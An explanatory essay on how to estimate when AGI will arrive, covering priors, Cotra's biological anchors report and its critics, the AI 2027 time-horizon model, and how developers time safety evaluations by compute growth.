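Suppose a forecaster thinks her model has a 60% chance of being sound, and without it she would put the probability of AGI within ten years at 20%, her fallback. If the model's estimate is 5%, her final figure should be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20%, or 11%. If the model's estimate is 80%, her final figure should be 56%. In both cases, doubt about the model moves her toward the fallback. The table shows how much the final figure depends on the fallback she chooses.

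| Fallback | Final figure if the model gives 5% | Final figure if the model gives 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 50% |
| 20% | 11% | 56% |
| 50% | 23% | 68% |

Ord and colleagues say that correcting for a possible flaw in an argument hardly matters for moderate probabilities, but they are considering arguments that are very unlikely to be flawed. If the chance of a flaw is 40%, the correction matters for almost every probability.

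To estimate P(A), they divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the physics, but their model left out reactions involving lithium-7. The bomb released the energy of 15 million tons of TNT instead of the predicted 4 to 8 million. As for calculations, studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong despite trying hard to avoid mistakes.

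For AI, the theory might be that capability depends mainly on training compute, and the model would estimate how much compute AGI needs and how fast developers can get it. Suppose a forecaster gives the theory an 80% chance of being adequate, the model an 80% chance of being adequate if the theory is, and the arithmetic a 95% chance of being correct. The chance that all three are sound is then about 61%. These inputs are guesses, but writing them down makes it harder to treat a model as certain just because nobody has found an error in it.

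A second argument can reduce the doubt. If two models each have a 40% chance of being flawed, and their flaws are independent, there is only a 16% chance that both are flawed. But timeline models often share their most doubtful assumption, that more compute will lead to AGI, so agreement between them reduces the doubt by less.

### What to believe without a model

Ord and colleagues consider the fallback the hardest term in their equation to estimate. *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) is the most careful attempt at one for AGI. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as any human. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort went into the field each year and that nobody has built AGI.

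The simplest approach treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Under a rule devised by Pierre-Simon Laplace, the chance of success next year is 1/(n + 2) after n years of failure. After 64 years of failure, the rule gives a 20% chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036. But it would also have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within the first ten, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

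Davidson's version lets the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that is 1/k, then after n failures the chance for the following year is 1/(k + n). (This is the simplest case, in which one imaginary success stands in for prior knowledge.) The chance of failing for m more years in a row is

(k + n − 1)/(k + n) × (k + n)/(k + n + 1) × … = (k + n − 1)/(k + n + m − 1),

because each numerator cancels the denominator before it. The chance of success within those m years is therefore

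m / (k − 1 + n + m).

To choose k, Davidson looked at several kinds of achievement, such as technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed eleven such technologies, with a median completion time of 75 years. He calls all his arguments from these comparisons fairly weak, but they led him to a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, with a central estimate of 1 in 300.

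By 2026 the field was 70 years old. With k = 300, the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/379, or 2.6%. With k = 100 it is 5.6%, and with k = 1,000 it is 0.9%.

With k = 300, seventy years without AGI reduce the chance for the next year only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. People who put a very low probability on AGI therefore can't base it mainly on the field's past failures. They must also have thought from the start that AGI would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

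It is also unclear what should count as a trial. Davidson recalculated the chance of AGI by 2036, defining a trial first as a percentage increase in the total research done so far, and then as a percentage increase in the compute used to develop the largest AI systems.

| Basis for counting trials | Low estimate | Central estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 1% | 4% | 9% |
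| Research effort | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Training compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |

The choice matters because research and compute have been growing fast. Computing power that doubles every two years doubles 35 times in 70 years. If training compute grows fivefold a year, it doubles 23 times in ten. At those rates, another ten years after the first 70 would add one seventh to the number of years but about two thirds to the number of doublings. Davidson combined the three measures, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible, and got an 8% probability of AGI by 2036. Other choices he found plausible gave probabilities from 1% to 18%.

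Real inventions don't have the same chance of success every year. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave much lower chances in the first years, but after a few decades their estimates were within a factor of two of the simpler model's, because Davidson didn't assume any knowledge of how many steps remained.

The bigger limitation is that his imaginary forecaster knows nothing about what AI systems can do. In 2021 Davidson thought this made the near-term figures too high, since the best systems were nowhere near AGI. Evidence since then probably suggests the figures are too low. Suppose the progress up to 2026 was ten times as likely if AGI arrives within ten years as if it doesn't. Then 2.6% becomes 21%, close to the fallback in the earlier example, while 0.9% becomes 9% and 5.6% becomes 37%. Nobody has measured that factor of ten,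 so a fallback for AGI is very uncertain.

### Using the brain as a yardstick

The best-known attempt to do better than such a prior is a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. She estimated how much compute would be enough to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. Since no such system existed, she used biological quantities as "anchors" for the estimate. Several started from the amount of computation in a human brain, and another was the computation done by all animal brains over the course of evolution.

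Cotra gave each anchor a weight, then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute, given falling prices, rising budgets and more efficient algorithms. She put the chance of transformative AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to *Biological Anchors*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog *Astral Codex Ten*.

Yudkowsky attacked the whole method in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), written as a dialogue. He pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive when a computer can draw 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for the comparison to mean anything, and he thought the same was true of computation. The date of AGI depends on how much compute is available, how much researchers know, and how much compute they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot only the first. He thought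 wide error bars didn't make the wrong quantity relevant.

He also expected the estimate to be too high. Researchers rarely forget how to do things, so the resources needed to build AGI by the most efficient known method keep falling, and over thirty years they might well find an entirely different method. In the dialogue, his opponents ask how an estimate can be both meaningless and too late. He grants that the objection has some force, but replies that the calculation provides very little information about the date and that he has other reasons for expecting AGI earlier.

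Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. His main defence, summed up in the title of his earlier post *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, was that Cotra's date is a rough upper limit. She had described one expensive route to transformative AI, and by the time somebody can afford it, somebody has probably taken either that route or a cheaper one. A new method would therefore only make AI arrive sooner.

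This is a good answer to the complaint that Cotra ignored new methods, but it works only if the expensive route leads to transformative AI. Yudkowsky doubted that it would, and suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thought something fairly close to the GPT design would probably work, given enough compute and some decades of further invention.

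They also disagreed about Platt's law, a joke that every forecast puts human-level AI thirty years away. Cotra's median was 32 years away, and Yudkowsky took this as a sign that she had adjusted uncertain numbers until the result sounded reasonable. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts fit the law rather poorly, and that people who had read the same report had medians ranging from under 15 years to his own 40. He also defended the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used the computing power of the brain to predict human-level AI by about 2010. Karnofsky argued that this was an impressive forecast for 1988 if human-level AI arrived within a few decades after 2010.

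### The number that was wrong

By 2026, people could check Cotra's inputs, though not yet her conclusion. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander finds that most of the report held up well. Cotra was roughly right about how much companies would spend and how quickly computing would get cheaper. Her strange collection of anchors did little harm because the extreme ones roughly cancelled out, and keeping only the most plausible anchor barely changes the date.

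Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the compute needed for a given result, was far too low. She assumed about 30% a year, but later data put it at about 200%. She relied mainly on one study of image recognition, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. She then lowered the rate, partly because researchers can't directly optimise for a transformative system that nobody has built. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching a 2012 image classifier was an easy one. Cotra had written that she spent less time on this input than on any other main input.

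The timeline from Cotra's model depended heavily on how fast effective compute (the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms) would grow. Alexander describes the gap that the model had to cross as twelve orders of magnitude, or a factor of a trillion. Cotra and Davidson, who built a later version of the model, expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it actually grew 10.7-fold. In a simplified calculation with constant growth, crossing the gap takes about 22 years at the expected rate and 12 years at the actual rate.

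| Inputs corrected | Annual growth in effective compute | Time to cross twelve orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 times | 22 years |
| Growth in compute only | 4.7 times | 18 years |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3 times | 13 years |
| Both | 10.7 times | 12 years |

(Cotra's own median was later than the first row implies, partly because she expected growth to slow down.) By contrast, a tenfold change in the compute required, in either direction, would change the wait at the corrected rate by only about a year. Critics had focused mostly on the anchors, where large errors mattered much less than they seemed to. One critic, the blogger Nostalgebraist, noticed that the figure on algorithms had little support, but mentioned it almost in passing.

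Alexander reports that when another analyst, John Crox, put the newer figures into Davidson's version, the predicted date of AGI moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander finds this encouraging for forecasting, because correcting two inputs was enough to produce a sensible date. The corrected date matches what many people in the field expect, but the encouragement is premature. Forecasters have tested Cotra's prediction of compute growth, which was mostly right, but nobody has tested the assumption that twelve orders of magnitude would be enough, because AGI hasn't arrived.

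By 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems, had noticed another weakness in Cotra's forecast. She used single values instead of ranges for inputs such as the rate of algorithmic progress. Her final distribution looked wide, but the width came largely from the anchors. The distribution gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly forecast.

### Does doubt make AI later?

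People often treat a late date as the modest choice. Karnofsky wrote that he and Cotra both tended to move their estimates later because they thought the burden of proof lay on anyone predicting such a dramatic change. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character called Humbali argues for a general rule. He says that a forecaster who expects AGI soon has concentrated her probability in a few years, so if she might be wrong, she should spread it over more years, which moves her median later.

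Yudkowsky answers with an extreme case. Humans existed for at least 50,000 years without building AGI, so someone who knew nothing else might guess that it will take about 50,000 more. The resulting probability distribution is very spread out, but it gives AGI only a 1% or 2% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Even Humbali has to admit that this forecaster sounds overconfident.

A person can become less certain about the date by giving more weight to both very early and very late arrival, without expecting it to be later. Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 15 years and she gives an 80% chance that it arrives in between 10 and 22.5 years. If her forecast follows a lognormal distribution (a bell curve in the logarithm of the waiting time), the chance of AGI within five years is well under 0.1%. If she widens the 80% range to between 3.75 and 60 years, the median stays at 15,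 but the chance of AGI within five years rises to about 15% and the chance that it takes more than 50 years rises to about 13%.

A forecaster needs a reason to think her errors lie in one direction before she moves her median. Yudkowsky, for example, moves his guesses somewhat later because events have tended to take longer than he expected. His point that knowledge accumulates is a reason to move Cotra's estimate earlier. A general reminder that forecasts are unreliable is not a reason to move an estimate in either direction, and Alexander criticises people who responded to the flaws in Cotra's report by continuing to believe that nothing unusual would happen.

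### A curve that reaches infinity

Some forecasters extend a trend in what AI systems can do instead of estimating how much compute AGI needs. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, relied partly on this kind of trend. In one version of its timeline model, each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the last.

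An infinite number of doublings then fit into a finite time, as they do for software efficiency when r stays above 1. Here that time is ten times the length of the first doubling, so if the first doubling takes five months, the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours.

| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes five months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
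|---|---|---|
| One hour | 37 months | 27 months |
| One second | 96 months | 43 months |

On the accelerating curve, a system that starts 3,600 times further behind reaches the threshold only 16 months later. In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal criticised the model for this insensitivity to its starting point, among other problems, and argued that little theory or data justified the curve.

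Eli Lifland, who had worked on the model, accepted some of the criticisms and revised it, but he defended the idea of acceleration. An AI that could do any task a human can, however long, would have an unlimited horizon, and a horizon that doubles at a constant pace never becomes unlimited. This is a decent argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AGI is possible, but it can't establish that the bend has begun, or that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last. If the reduction were 5%, the horizon would become infinite after 100 months instead of 50, and if it were 20%, after 25 months.

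Early data can't settle this either. After a year, the horizon on the accelerating curve is only about 15% longer than on the steady one, too small a difference to detect reliably. After three years it is about 30 times longer. When Kokotajlo and colleagues later graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, they found that measurable progress was about two thirds of the predicted pace. At that rate, something they expected in two years would take three. The grading is a useful check on the near future, but the date of AGI in their model depends mostly on the curve's later shape.

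### Dates for different events

According to Alexander, most forecasts as of 2026 put AGI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, with the later dates coming mainly from people who expect current methods to fail. The range is wide partly because forecasters disagree about which event the date refers to.

Davidson's AGI has to be as cheap as a human worker, while Cotra's transformative AI only has to have a large enough effect on the world. *AI 2027* focuses particularly on the point where AI can seriously speed up AI research, and Alexander reports the team's guess that this requires a time horizon between a few weeks and a few months. The forecasting site Metaculus has one question about a "weakly general" system, which has to pass several tests of language and reasoning and play an old video game, and another about a stronger system that can also assemble a model car. Forecasters have generally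 expected the stronger system several years after the weaker one.

Even small changes of wording can affect a forecast. In a survey of 352 researchers who had presented work at two AI conferences in 2015, one group gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 44 years. Another group was asked about every occupation instead, and gave a 50% chance within 121 years. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should hardly come later than the first. The second group had first answered questions about a series of particular jobs, and may have felt obliged to put the last and hardest step well after the others. The 77-year gap between the two answers is larger than most of the disagreements between rival models.

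### Should governments use such probabilities?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have argued since 2024 that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid impact from the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI extinction have neither a good set of comparable cases nor a theory, so they can rely only on personal judgement. A good record of forecasting elections doesn't show that someone can judge an event unlike any before it.

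Most of this applies to AGI timelines too, though somewhat less strongly. A forecaster who predicts AGI for 2035 can also say what she expects AI to do by 2028, and people can check that. Governments have to act on some view of the probability, even if they never state it, and this is a harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's position. A government that spends nothing on preparation is acting as though it probably won't need it.

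An imprecise estimate can be enough to make a decision. Suppose a precaution would prevent a loss 200 times its cost if AGI arrived within ten years, and would otherwise be wasted. The precaution is worth taking if the chance of AGI is above 0.5%. Davidson's prior gave between 0.9% and 5.6%, so a government would make the same decision with any of his values for k. If the loss were only 30 times the cost, the chance would have to exceed 3.3%, and the decision would depend on which value it chose. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning is strongest in cases like the second, especially when the precaution is expensive or restricts what people may do.

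### Decisions that don't wait for a date

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has compared the arrival of AGI to a message that aliens will land in thirty years. People would at least plan what to do and when to start, rather than ignore the message for twenty-nine years. Yudkowsky similarly advises people with no special knowledge of the date to adopt policies that work with two years of warning or less.

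One such policy is to test models whenever their compute has grown by a fixed factor. Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute. It also aimed for a safety margin, so that tests would give warning while a model still needed six times as much effective compute to reach the dangerous level. OpenAI's first framework, published the same year, called for tests at every twofold increase, and Google DeepMind's, published in 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase. The companies have since revised these documents. The differences between the intervals suggest that the companies chose them by judgement, since no theory could predict how quickly a dangerous ability might develop.

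In the worst case, a model reaches the alarm level just after a test. The next test comes after a fourfold increase in effective compute, which leaves a further 1.5-fold increase (6/4) before the dangerous level. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, the company tests about every seven months and has at least two months left after the alarm. If growth speeds up, the tests come sooner without anyone revising a forecast.

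The increases in compute between tests have to be smaller than the range over which a threshold can be forecast. Snell and colleagues could forecast some thresholds a fourfold increase in compute ahead, but others only about a twofold increase ahead, so testing at fourfold steps might miss the warning. An ability can also improve without extra training compute, as GPT-5.6 Sol's did on ARC-AGI-3 after a change of settings, so developers need to test again after such changes.

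The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, allows for this. Companies that sign it agree to evaluate their models at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute, stage of development or other changes. They also agree to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk they have already reached. They can give this estimate as a range or a probability distribution instead of a single date.

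Companies still need those estimates, because some precautions take longer than a test's margin allows. A company that needs a year to protect its model from theft can't wait for a test that gives it only two months' warning. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year and the company tests at every fourfold increase, it would need a safety margin of about 43-fold, instead of sixfold, to get a year's warning.
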